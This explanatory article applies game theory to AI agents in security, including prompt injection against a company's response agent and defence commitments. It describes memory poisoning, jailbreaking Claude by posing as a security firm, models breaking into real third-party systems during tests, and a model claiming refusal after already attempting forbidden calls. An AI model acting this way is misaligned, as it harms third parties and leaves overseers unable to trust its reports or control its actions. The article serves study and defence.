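# Game theory of AI agents in security: attackers, defenders, users and oversight institutions

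## Players, payoffs and equilibrium in a security workflow

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer security fits this description well, because attackers choose targets and defenders place defences, each anticipating the other. Until recently, people made these choices and used software to carry them out, but AI agents now make some of them. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps, with some freedom to choose those steps. Agents attack computer systems, defend them and do tasks for ordinary users, while companies, auditors and governments try to set limits on all of these uses.

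A security workflow is the sequence of tasks by which an organisation finds weaknesses, detects attacks, responds and recovers. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes the older kind of workflow as a fixed loop of detection and response that follows prewritten rules. This workflow copes with routine events, but only if people can rewrite the rules faster than threats change. An AI agent in the same position chooses its steps as it goes, and an attacker can try to influence those choices.

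### A company, its agent and the parties around it

Suppose a company has put an AI agent in charge of first response. The agent reads security alerts and a shared mailbox where staff and suppliers report problems. It can isolate a machine, cutting it off from the network, and revoke credentials, so that a password or access key stops working. The agent has authority to take some of these actions, meaning that its permissions and credentials allow them without further approval. It has to ask an employee before taking the others, such as isolating the server that takes customers' orders. Li and Zhu recommend roughly this division, with the agent handling routine cases and passing ambiguous or high-impact ones to a person.

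An attacker can write some of what the agent reads, because anyone can send mail to a shared mailbox and whoever controls a machine can shape its alerts. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in what an AI system reads so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. A message that looks like a supplier's fault report might contain a line telling the agent to revoke the security team's credentials. Finally, an auditor occasionally checks whether the company follows the rules on how much its agent may do alone.

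| Party | Aims | Possible actions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, through its agent | Few breaches, little interrupted work, low running costs | Watch a machine, isolate it, revoke credentials, ask for approval, wait | Alerts and mail, some of them false |
| Attacker | Data, money or disruption, at low cost and low risk | Probe, plant instructions, break in, spread, go elsewhere | Perhaps weaknesses unknown to the company; little about the agent's private instructions |
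| Employee | Finished work, no blame for a breach | Read a request and decide, approve without reading, refuse | The agent's account of the case, plus knowledge of the business that the agent lacks |
| Auditor | A company that keeps the rules, at a tolerable cost of checking | Inspect records, test the agent, report a failing, skip the check | Mostly what the company has recorded, after the event |

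The table has no row for the agent because it treats the agent as the company's instrument. This modelling choice is reasonable as long as the agent pursues the company's aims unless somebody interferes. Researchers give the agent different roles depending on what they want to study. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the tool-using agent the defender, so the agent chooses the moves and receives the payoffs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) models a network whose machines are language-model agents, with a separate attacker and defender competing for control of them.

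### Best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when acting, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one player. It can include things other than money, so a company's payoff might combine stolen records with hours of lost work. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare average payoffs, so the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.

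A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If every player's choice is a best response to all the other choices, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them gains by changing only their own choice. In the announcement test from *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004), strategies are in equilibrium if nobody would want to reconsider after everyone announced theirs at the same moment. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which introduced the idea, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with set probabilities. Game theorists call such a choice a mixed strategy, and an inspector who audits on random days is using one.

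An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for every player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Holt and Roth recount that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first ran the game at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour poorly. Players in many later experiments did cooperate to some degree. But cooperation that is not an equilibrium tends to be hard to sustain, so the concept is still useful for identifying cooperation that is likely to break down, even when it predicts behaviour poorly.

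### One watcher, two machines

Suppose the agent can watch only one of two machines closely at a time. The first is the payroll server, where an unwatched breach costs the company 10. The second is a test server, where it costs 4. Watching a machine stops any attack on it. The attacker strikes one machine without knowing which of them the agent is watching, and gains exactly what the company loses. A game in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss is a zero-sum game. The company's losses are:

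| | Attacker strikes payroll | Attacker strikes test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent watches payroll | 0 | 4 |
| Agent watches test | 10 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to switch after learning the other's choice. If the agent always watches payroll, the attacker strikes the test server and the company loses 4. But if the attacker always strikes the test server, the agent should watch that instead, and then the attacker should switch to payroll. This cycle repeats, so any equilibrium must involve random choices.

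If the agent watches payroll with probability p, the company loses 10 × (1 − p) on average from a strike on payroll and 4 × p from a strike on the test server. The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected loss, so the agent does best to make the two equal. Setting 10 − 10p = 4p gives p = 10/14, or 5/7, and the expected loss is 4 × 5/7 = 20/7, about 2.86. If the agent always watched payroll, the company would lose 4. Choosing with a fair coin is worse than that, because an attacker who strikes payroll then causes an expected loss of 5.

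The attacker's strategy is found the same way. If the attacker strikes payroll with probability q, watching payroll leaves the company an expected loss of 4 × (1 − q), and watching the test server leaves 10 × q. These are equal at q = 4/14, or 2/7. The attacker therefore strikes the test server more often, because the agent guards payroll more closely as the more valuable target. In this equilibrium, an average of 29 in 49 strikes succeed, and 25 of those 29 breaches hit the test server, so judging the defence by the number of breaches would make it look worse than it is.

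Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call the method equalising payoffs, and their opening example has the same structure. One player hides one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. For any two prizes a and b arranged this way, the value of the game is ab/(a + b), which gives 2/3 of a coin in this example and 40/14 for the servers.

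John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the largest expected gain one side can guarantee equals the smallest expected loss to which the other can limit itself. By watching payroll 5/7 of the time, the company keeps its expected loss at 20/7 against any attacker, including a careless one or one who has read the policy, as long as the attacker cannot see each random draw before striking. Holt and Roth note that a mixed strategy can also describe a population instead of one person who randomises. Here, that would be a group of attackers of whom two in seven target payroll.

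### Gains that do not mirror losses

A real attacker's gain from a breach rarely equals the victim's loss. If the company's losses remain 10 for payroll and 4 for the test server, but the attacker gains only 2 from payroll and 4 from the test server, perhaps because the test server holds source code that a rival would buy, the game becomes general-sum. The agent makes this attacker indifferent between the two targets by watching payroll with probability p, where 2 × (1 − p) = 4p, so in the Nash equilibrium it watches payroll only one third of the time. The attacker's probabilities don't change because they depend on the company's losses, and the company's expected loss is still 20/7.

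The new equilibrium strategy is risky if the company has misjudged the attacker. If this attacker wants payroll, watching payroll a third of the time gives an expected loss of 10 × 2/3, or 6.67. The earlier mix, which watches payroll 5/7 of the time, keeps the expected loss to 20/7 against any attacker. In this example, that cautious strategy does as well as the equilibrium strategy and requires no guess about motives. A defender who can commit to a mix before the attacker moves, as in a Stackelberg game, may do better than with either. Nash pointed out that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not be true of general-sum games. When equilibria differ in value, the definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

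The main reason to accept these complications is that a defender has work to do besides defending. An agent that isolates every machine prevents many breaches but also stops the company from operating. Zhang and colleagues include this tradeoff in their payoffs for prompt injection against a tool-using agent. The defender scores 1 for finishing the user's task with no successful attack, −0.2 if both the attack and the task fail, and −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not the task gets done. The attacker scores 1 for success and 0.05 for a well-formed attempt that fails. The two payoffs add up to 1.05, −0.15 or 0 depending on the outcome, so no zero-sum game could represent them. The gap between −0.2 and −1 determines how much unnecessary caution the defender should accept to avoid a compromise. Zhang and colleagues chose that gap, and a hospital and a web shop would presumably choose differently.

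They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, starting the defender from a model with nine billion parameters. In 1,187 test cases where the attacker adapted its later injections to what it had seen, 41.3% of attacks succeeded against the model before this training. Adversarial training reduced this to 25.8%, and a final stage, in which the defender imitated verified safe runs by stronger models, reduced it to 0.2%. Safe completion of tasks rose from 39.6% to 76.2% over the whole process. Most of the improvement came from the imitation stage, although the stronger models produced those runs under attack from the co-trained attackers. The procedure does not show that the final defender is in equilibrium, because the attacker in the test had fixed weights and a newly trained one might do better.

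### Hidden types and changing states

The games so far have assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs and that play lasts one round. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) drops both assumptions in a general framework for attackers, defenders and users. Each player has a private type, which covers traits such as skill, intent or carelessness. Each also has a set of actions and may choose among them at random. Payoffs depend on all players' actions and types and on the state of the system. Players hold beliefs about the types they cannot see and revise them as evidence arrives.

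A game in which some players do not know others' types or payoffs is a game of incomplete information. The two-machine game had complete information because the attacker knew the rules and all the numbers, even though it could not see where the agent was looking. Suppose that of 10,000 messages to the shared mailbox, 200 come from hostile senders. Sixty per cent of hostile messages ask the agent to revoke somebody's credentials, compared with 2% of honest ones. That makes 120 hostile requests and 196 honest ones, so by Bayes' rule a sender who asks for a revocation is hostile with probability 120/316, or 38%, up from 2% before the agent read the message. But hostile senders choose how often to make these requests, and they will make fewer once they learn that the requests reveal them as likely to be hostile.

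Two equations carry the framework through time. Zhu writes the first as

s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k), θ, noise)

In words, the next state of the system depends on its present state s, the actions a that all the players have just taken, their types θ, and chance. For the company, the state includes which machines the attacker controls, which are isolated, which credentials still work and what is sitting in the mailbox. If the agent isolates an infected laptop at step k, the laptop is off the network at step k+1, but the attacker may already have copied a password from it, with a probability that depends on the attacker's skill. The second equation is

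o(i, k) = g(i)(s(k), a(k), θ, noise)

Each player i has a separate function g, which gives what that player observes at step k. The observation depends on the same inputs, but it is partial and noisy. For example, the agent sees an alert that may be false. The attacker sees the connection drop but cannot tell whether the agent has found the intrusion or the laptop's owner has gone home.

*Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper as the first general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the state can change during play. A repeated game, in which the same players meet again under unchanged conditions, is the special case with a single state. Players care about the sum of their payoffs over time, usually with a discount. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a loss of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 today. When everyone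 can see the state, game theorists use a stricter notion of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response from every state onwards, even from states that nobody expected to reach. This rules out empty threats. A company may announce that it will shut down its whole network at the first sign of intrusion, but an attacker who knows what a shutdown would cost the company need not believe it. When players have hidden types, the corresponding concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

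The Agentic Network Security Game, a simulator built by Lanier and colleagues, illustrates the framework. The attacker plants instructions in content that the networked agents read. An agent compromised this way pursues the attacker's goals, possibly while still completing its ordinary task, and can pass the instructions on. The defender sees only noisy signals and can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate an agent. The attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe to find out which agents it still controls. Each side values outcomes independently, so the game is general-sum.

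Nobody can solve such a game on paper, because the value of a pair of strategies can only be estimated by running the simulator many times. Researchers therefore look for approximate equilibria and measure the error by exploitability, the most that either player could gain by switching strategy alone. In the two-machine game, if both sides choose a machine by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is 3.5. The agent could cut it to 2 by always watching payroll, and the attacker could raise it to 5 by always striking payroll. Either player would gain 1.5, so the exploitability is 1.5, compared with zero at the equilibrium found above. For the agent network, Lanier and colleagues computed exploitability within a pool of seven strategies per side. Low exploitability there means that none of the seven attackers in the pool can do much better, but an attacker outside the pool might.

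Zhu acknowledges that equilibrium analysis suits settings stable enough for players to settle into an equilibrium, while many intrusions are brief and both the systems and the attackers keep changing. For these cases Zhu suggests models of learning, or strategies that limit regret, meaning the shortfall against the best choice in hindsight. Zhu also sketches equilibria among language models that adjust to one another through prompts. Holt and Roth report laboratory games in which human behaviour converges quickly on equilibrium, and others in which equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play. The guarantee in the zero-sum case still holds because it doesn't depend on the attacker being clever, but predictions about what attackers will do are much more vulnerable to these problems.

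### What cryptographers mean by a security game

Cryptographers also use the phrase "security game", but they mean something different. A challenger flips a hidden coin and, depending on the result, gives an adversary one of two things, such as the encryption of one message or of another. The adversary then guesses which one it received. Its advantage is the amount by which it beats pure guessing, and a scheme counts as secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The adversary has no costs or alternative targets, and the defender follows a fixed procedure, so there are no payoffs to balance and therefore no equilibrium.

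*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applies this design to AI agents under a threat model close to the company's. The attacker can write documents and tool outputs that the agent reads, but cannot change the agent's instructions. A coin flip determines whether the agent receives a harmless text or a hostile one. The test checks whether the agent has obeyed a planted instruction, revealed another customer's secret or named a forbidden action. Advantage here is the rate of such violations on hostile texts minus the rate on the matching harmless ones. In 576 runs on two very small models, the advantage was 0.375 with no defence and 0.438 with markers around the untrusted text indicating that the model should treat it as data. Combining filtering with access controls that removed the forbidden material before the model saw it reduced the advantage to zero.

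The markers seemed to do harm, but the evidence is only 21 violations with them against 18 without them, in 48 hostile runs each. The effect was also mixed, since leaks of secrets rose from 3 to 9 while forbidden actions fell from 15 to 11. The zero result is stronger evidence, but its scope is narrow. The test looks for exact strings, so it would miss a paraphrased secret, and the hostile texts did not adapt to the defence.

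A game-theoretic model can use a measured attack success rate to estimate whether an attack is worth making. Suppose a hostile message costs the attacker $1 to prepare and earns $10 if the agent obeys it. The attacker profits on average if the agent obeys more than 10% of the time. A defence that cuts the success rate from 40% to 20% halves the expected harm from each message, but the attacker still has reason to send them because each brings in $2 on average, twice its cost. At a success rate of 5%, the attacker loses money on average and has reason to stop.

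## How autonomy changes the risk

A static generative system returns text, code or images on request and takes no action itself. If an employee pastes a suspicious message into one and asks what to do, the system may give bad advice, but nothing happens to the network until the employee follows it. A company's AI agent can read the same message, reach the same wrong conclusion and revoke credentials itself. "Autonomy" is a loose name for the several properties that separate the two systems, most of which a designer can grant or withhold one at a time.

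### What autonomy consists of

People usually take an agent's autonomy to mean that it acts through tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP* that a reader can ignore harmful text and a filter can catch it, but a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. Tools also let outsiders exploit the agent's permissions. A stranger with no right to revoke an employee's password can get it revoked by persuading the agent to do it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has none.

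Outsiders can attack an agent through prompt injection, which depends on the agent reading material that third parties write. A static system mostly sees what its user types or pastes, whereas an agent fetches mail, web pages and the output of other programs. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) locates the weakness at the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data. Reading outside material is much more dangerous when the agent also has wide powers. An agent with wide powers that took input only from a locked console would be hard for an outsider to reach, and a system that read every message but could only write summaries could do no harm beyond misleading its readers.

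An agent's memory allows one successful attack to affect many later tasks. Suppose a hostile message gets the agent to record that an outside address belongs to the security team. The agent may obey a request from that address long after staff have deleted the message. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and describes attacks of this kind that look normal both when the attacker plants the text and when the agent acts on it. In one of the studies, attackers who could only send ordinary queries succeeded in planting false memories 98.2% of the time. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so researchers had no standard way to measure progress against them.

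Planning over many steps gives an attacker more opportunities. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it to hostile text that manipulates it successfully, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Long plans are also harder to check, because a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless. The company's agent might look up who works on payroll, export a file and mail it to a supplier. Each action could be within its permissions, yet the sequence would leak the payroll data. Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments in which combinations of individually harmless calls succeeded as attacks more than 90% of the time.

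Software also runs fast and in many copies. Speed increases the number of tasks and reduces the time people have to notice a mistake. Copying makes mistakes happen together, because a message that fools one copy will probably fool the others. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a trick, about ten will fall for it. With 1,000 identical copies of an agent, the average could also be ten per trick, but 99 tricks might fool no copy and one might fool all of them. A company may not survive those thousand simultaneous mistakes, even if it can absorb ten at a time.

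### The expected loss

A rough model combines these properties:

expected loss = number of tasks × chance that an attacker influences a task × chance that nobody stops the result × damage

Suppose the company handles 1,000 alerts and messages a day, attackers influence 1% of them, and each bad output that is acted on costs $1,000. With a static system, staff read the advice and act on 10% of the bad outputs, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $1,000 a day. If an agent carries out every output instead, the third factor becomes 1 and the expected loss rises to $10,000 a day. The whole increase comes from removing the staff review that stopped 90% of the bad outputs, since the model is no easier to fool than before.

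The company can also reduce the cost of each bad result. If it can undo 90% of the damage in time, for example by restoring credentials before their owner needs them, each bad result costs $100 and the loss returns to $1,000. By this arithmetic, an agent that acts without a human check but only in reversible ways is as safe as a careful employee with a static system.

Each property of autonomy changes at least one factor in the risk. Reading outside material and keeping memory raise the chance that an attacker influences the agent. Tools remove the pause in which somebody might stop the agent's output from taking effect. Long plans can increase the damage and make it harder to see which step to stop. Speed increases the number of tasks and leaves less time for repairs.

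### When attackers respond

The calculation so far treats the 1% as fixed, like a hardware fault rate. But attackers decide how much effort to spend, and an agent with greater authority is a more valuable target.

Suppose the attacker gains $200 from each bad result that goes through. The attacker uses the easiest openings first, so the first task of the day costs $2 to influence, the tenth $20 and the hundredth $200. To maximize profit, the attacker continues until the next task would cost more than it brings in. When staff act on 10% of bad outputs, an influenced task is worth $20 on average, so the attacker stops at the tenth, which gives the 1% influence rate from before. When an agent acts on every bad output, an influenced task is worth $200 and the attacker continues to the hundredth. The influence rate rises to 10%, and the company loses $100,000 a day instead of the $10,000 from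 the simple calculation.

The value of being able to undo damage now depends on whether the company also takes back the attacker's gain. Cancelling a fraudulent payment does both. Resetting a password after an attacker has copied a mailbox limits further damage, but the attacker keeps the copy.

| Arrangement | Daily loss at a fixed 1% influence rate | Tasks influenced when the attacker responds | Daily loss when the attacker responds |
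|---|---|---|---|
| Staff act on 10% of bad outputs | $1,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Agent always acts | $10,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Agent always acts; company undoes 90% of the damage and of the attacker's gain | $1,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Agent always acts; company undoes 90% of the damage, attacker keeps the gain | $1,000 | 100 | $10,000 |

The size of the effect depends on the invented costs. If the cost of each further task rose faster, the attacker would respond less. An attacker who sends the same message to thousands of companies, without knowing what any of their agents are allowed to do, will not respond to one company's settings. The simple calculation is about right for this attacker.

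There is little evidence on how criminals choose which agents to attack. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that opportunistic criminals use prompt injection, among other methods, against deployments of AI software such as the agent platform OpenClaw. The report does not count these attacks or compare agents with different amounts of authority.

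### Careless use of static systems

People already run AI-written code they haven't read and follow AI advice they don't understand, so one might object that an agent only automates existing carelessness and differs from a static system only in degree. The model partly supports this objection, because a static system would cost the company exactly as much as the agent if staff acted on every bad output. An agent that has to ask before every action is also not very different from a static system with a button for carrying out its advice.

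But a difference of degree can still be large, especially when attackers respond to it. Suppose staff act on half of all bad outputs. At a fixed influence rate, the company loses $5,000 a day, half as much as with the agent. If the attacker responds, each influenced task is worth $100 to them, so they stop at the fiftieth and the company loses $25,000, compared with $100,000 with the agent. The agent acts on twice the share of bad outputs, but the company loses four times as much. The real share on which staff act may differ from both figures used here, and a company would need to measure it before deciding how much risk an agent adds.

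Chu argues that agents do more than scale up the risks of language models, because filters on input and output are enough for a model that keeps no state. This overstates what filters can do, since plausible but faulty code can pass through them and a careless person can run it. Chu's argument is stronger for attacks stored in an agent's memory, because a model that starts afresh with each request has nowhere to store an outsider's text, however careless its user is.

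### The same model as chatbot and as agent

The calculations above assumed that a model is equally easy to misuse in both roles. Researchers have tested this mainly with requests that the model ought to refuse. Refusal is one thing that can stop a bad result, so if models refuse less often as agents, the third factor rises for this reason too. However, the harmful requests in these tests mostly come from the user, not from instructions hidden in a supplier's mail.

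Cartagena and Teixeira recount a 2024 experiment in which a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Tests with AgentHarm, a benchmark from the same year, also found that models carried out harmful tasks with tools surprisingly often.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with and without tools, changing little else. They gave the models harmful requests that combined a picture with a question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models either answered directly or could first zoom in, label objects, read any text in the picture or run code on it, as many times as they chose. Every model refused less often with tools on each of three benchmarks.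 The rate of failing to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest rise.

The content of the tool results seems to matter little. The average failure rate stayed at about 34% when the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model already inclined to answer may call more tools.

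The tools in this experiment could only examine pictures, so the harmful output was still text. The experiment therefore measures the effect of working in a loop with tools separately from the effect of having more power. The effect of the loop is fairly small. If loss rose in proportion to failed refusals, the loop would multiply the expected loss for GPT-5.4 by about 1.15, whereas removing the human check in the company example multiplied expected loss by ten.

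The gap between how a model behaves in chat and how it behaves with tools can be larger when the tools themselves can do harm. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets for finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set contained a chat request, a version with tools for jobs such as wiring money or retrieving a patient's record, and a third version that added pressure to comply. Automatic rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. The researchers tested five models with freely downloadable weights. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call with tools and ordinary prompting, depending on the model.

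Some of this gap may come from wording, because the prompts for the tool-using versions named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system's instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rate fell from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

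Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring this pattern prevented some unsafe tool calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to examine which parts of an agent's context weaken refusal.

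Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models' refusals matched their actions within a single run. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields and used prompts designed to talk them into forbidden actions. When the system's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. A supervisor who read only the final messages would have counted all of these runs as refusals.

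Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the best overall record, attempting no forbidden call in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it often did so by using no tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden attempts, depending on the model. The researchers then added a program that blocked forbidden calls. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, but under neutral instructions it reduced the share of runs that exposed private data by 6 to 31 percentage points. This gives the company a reason to enforce permissions outside the model, where they still apply when the model fails to refuse.

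### Attackers who use agents

Attackers can use agents too. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a case in which they did. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests.

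In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Attackers once had to do this by hand, so every new detection rule made more work for them. If agents do it, the attacker's best response to a new rule takes less time and effort. However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases from its own services, so the report does not show how common such operations are.

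In August 2026 the Israeli cybersecurity firm Dream described a campaign against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that, by Dream's count, up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents estimated how likely each line of attack was to succeed and changed priorities as results came in. They relied on familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords, but found and combined them quickly.

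The attack was probably not fully autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers had used AI agents against government agencies, but Blanchard and Satter reported for Reuters that the ministry described a mixture of manual work and agents. Dream sells security products and declined to share its data with Reuters, so the ministry's more cautious description deserves more weight. The ministry still said, in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), that agents make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale.

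Cheaper attacks raise the expected loss even for companies that use no agents. If the attacker's costs in the earlier example fall by half, the attacker influences 20 tasks a day where staff check the output and 200 where an agent always acts. The company's daily loss doubles to $2,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm while doing its assigned task, even if no attacker misleads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Each also used one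 agent working alone, unlike the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded data about its users and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. The model then used credentials leaked by one of these machines to enter that firm's database. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it identified the system as real, but it continued in most reruns. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into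 third parties' systems.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the cases. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that this judgment had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the incidents happened because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and read the evidence with a bias towards continuing. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

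In reruns, a reminder about which systems were within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Similarly, Takehi and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse a harmful request when it was repeated near the end of a run. The company therefore can't assume that a rule in its agent's opening instructions will still restrain the agent hours later.

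This kind of harm can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test as well.

It is hard to estimate how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the risk, because the simulation software was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour and the models that treated their surroundings as simulated were correct. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. But many of those transcripts came from training environments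 in which the model could not affect anything real, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would make the risk look far too small.

These incidents also complicate the earlier choice to treat the agent as the company's instrument, because the agents did things their operator did not want even though nobody had interfered. The expected-loss model can include such cases if its second factor becomes the chance that a task goes wrong for any reason. The simple calculation estimates losses from accidents better than losses from attacks, because attackers target the agents with the most authority.

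Multiplying the factors can still mislead, because whatever causes the agent's error may also cause the check to fail. Anthropic tested a monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Suppose the company expects 1% of tasks to go wrong and its monitor to miss 10% of those. If the two chances are independent, one task in 1,000 ends in unchecked harm. But if the reasoning that misleads the agent always misleads the monitor too, the figure is one in 100.

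## Committing to a defence before the attacker moves

In the two-machine game, the agent and the attacker each chose without seeing the other's strategy. Real defences are usually in place before an attack, and a patient attacker can study them first. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. A defender who can make a believable commitment often does better than one who moves at the same time as the attacker, even though the attacker sees the defender's strategy before responding.

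### Why commitment can pay

In this small game, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) uses these payoffs to show how the order of moves matters. If both players move at once, the leader plays U, which gives a higher payoff than D whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), which gives the leader a payoff of 1.

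Now suppose the leader can commit to D. The follower's best response is R, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to a random mixture. If the leader plays U with probability x, the follower expects x from L and 1 − x from R, so R remains a best response as long as x is at most 1/2. The leader's payoff against R is 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, which reaches 2.5 at x = 1/2. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, so the payoff of 2.5 assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. This assumption matters little, because if the leader plays U 49% of the time, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader gets 2.49. Game theorists call the best commitment under this tie-breaking rule a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

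The leader gains by giving up the option to switch to U. Once the follower has settled on R, the leader would prefer to play U every time and get 3, but a follower who expected that would play L. Under the same rule for ties, a leader who can commit never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk give a simple proof that such a leader also never does worse than in a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player.

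The commitment works only if the follower sees it. Suppose the follower sees it with probability q and otherwise expects U and plays L. With the even mixture, the leader then gets 2.5 if the follower sees the commitment and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.5 + 2q. The leader gets 1 by playing U without committing, so the mixture is worthwhile only if q is above 1/4.

### Targets, coverage and the standard solution

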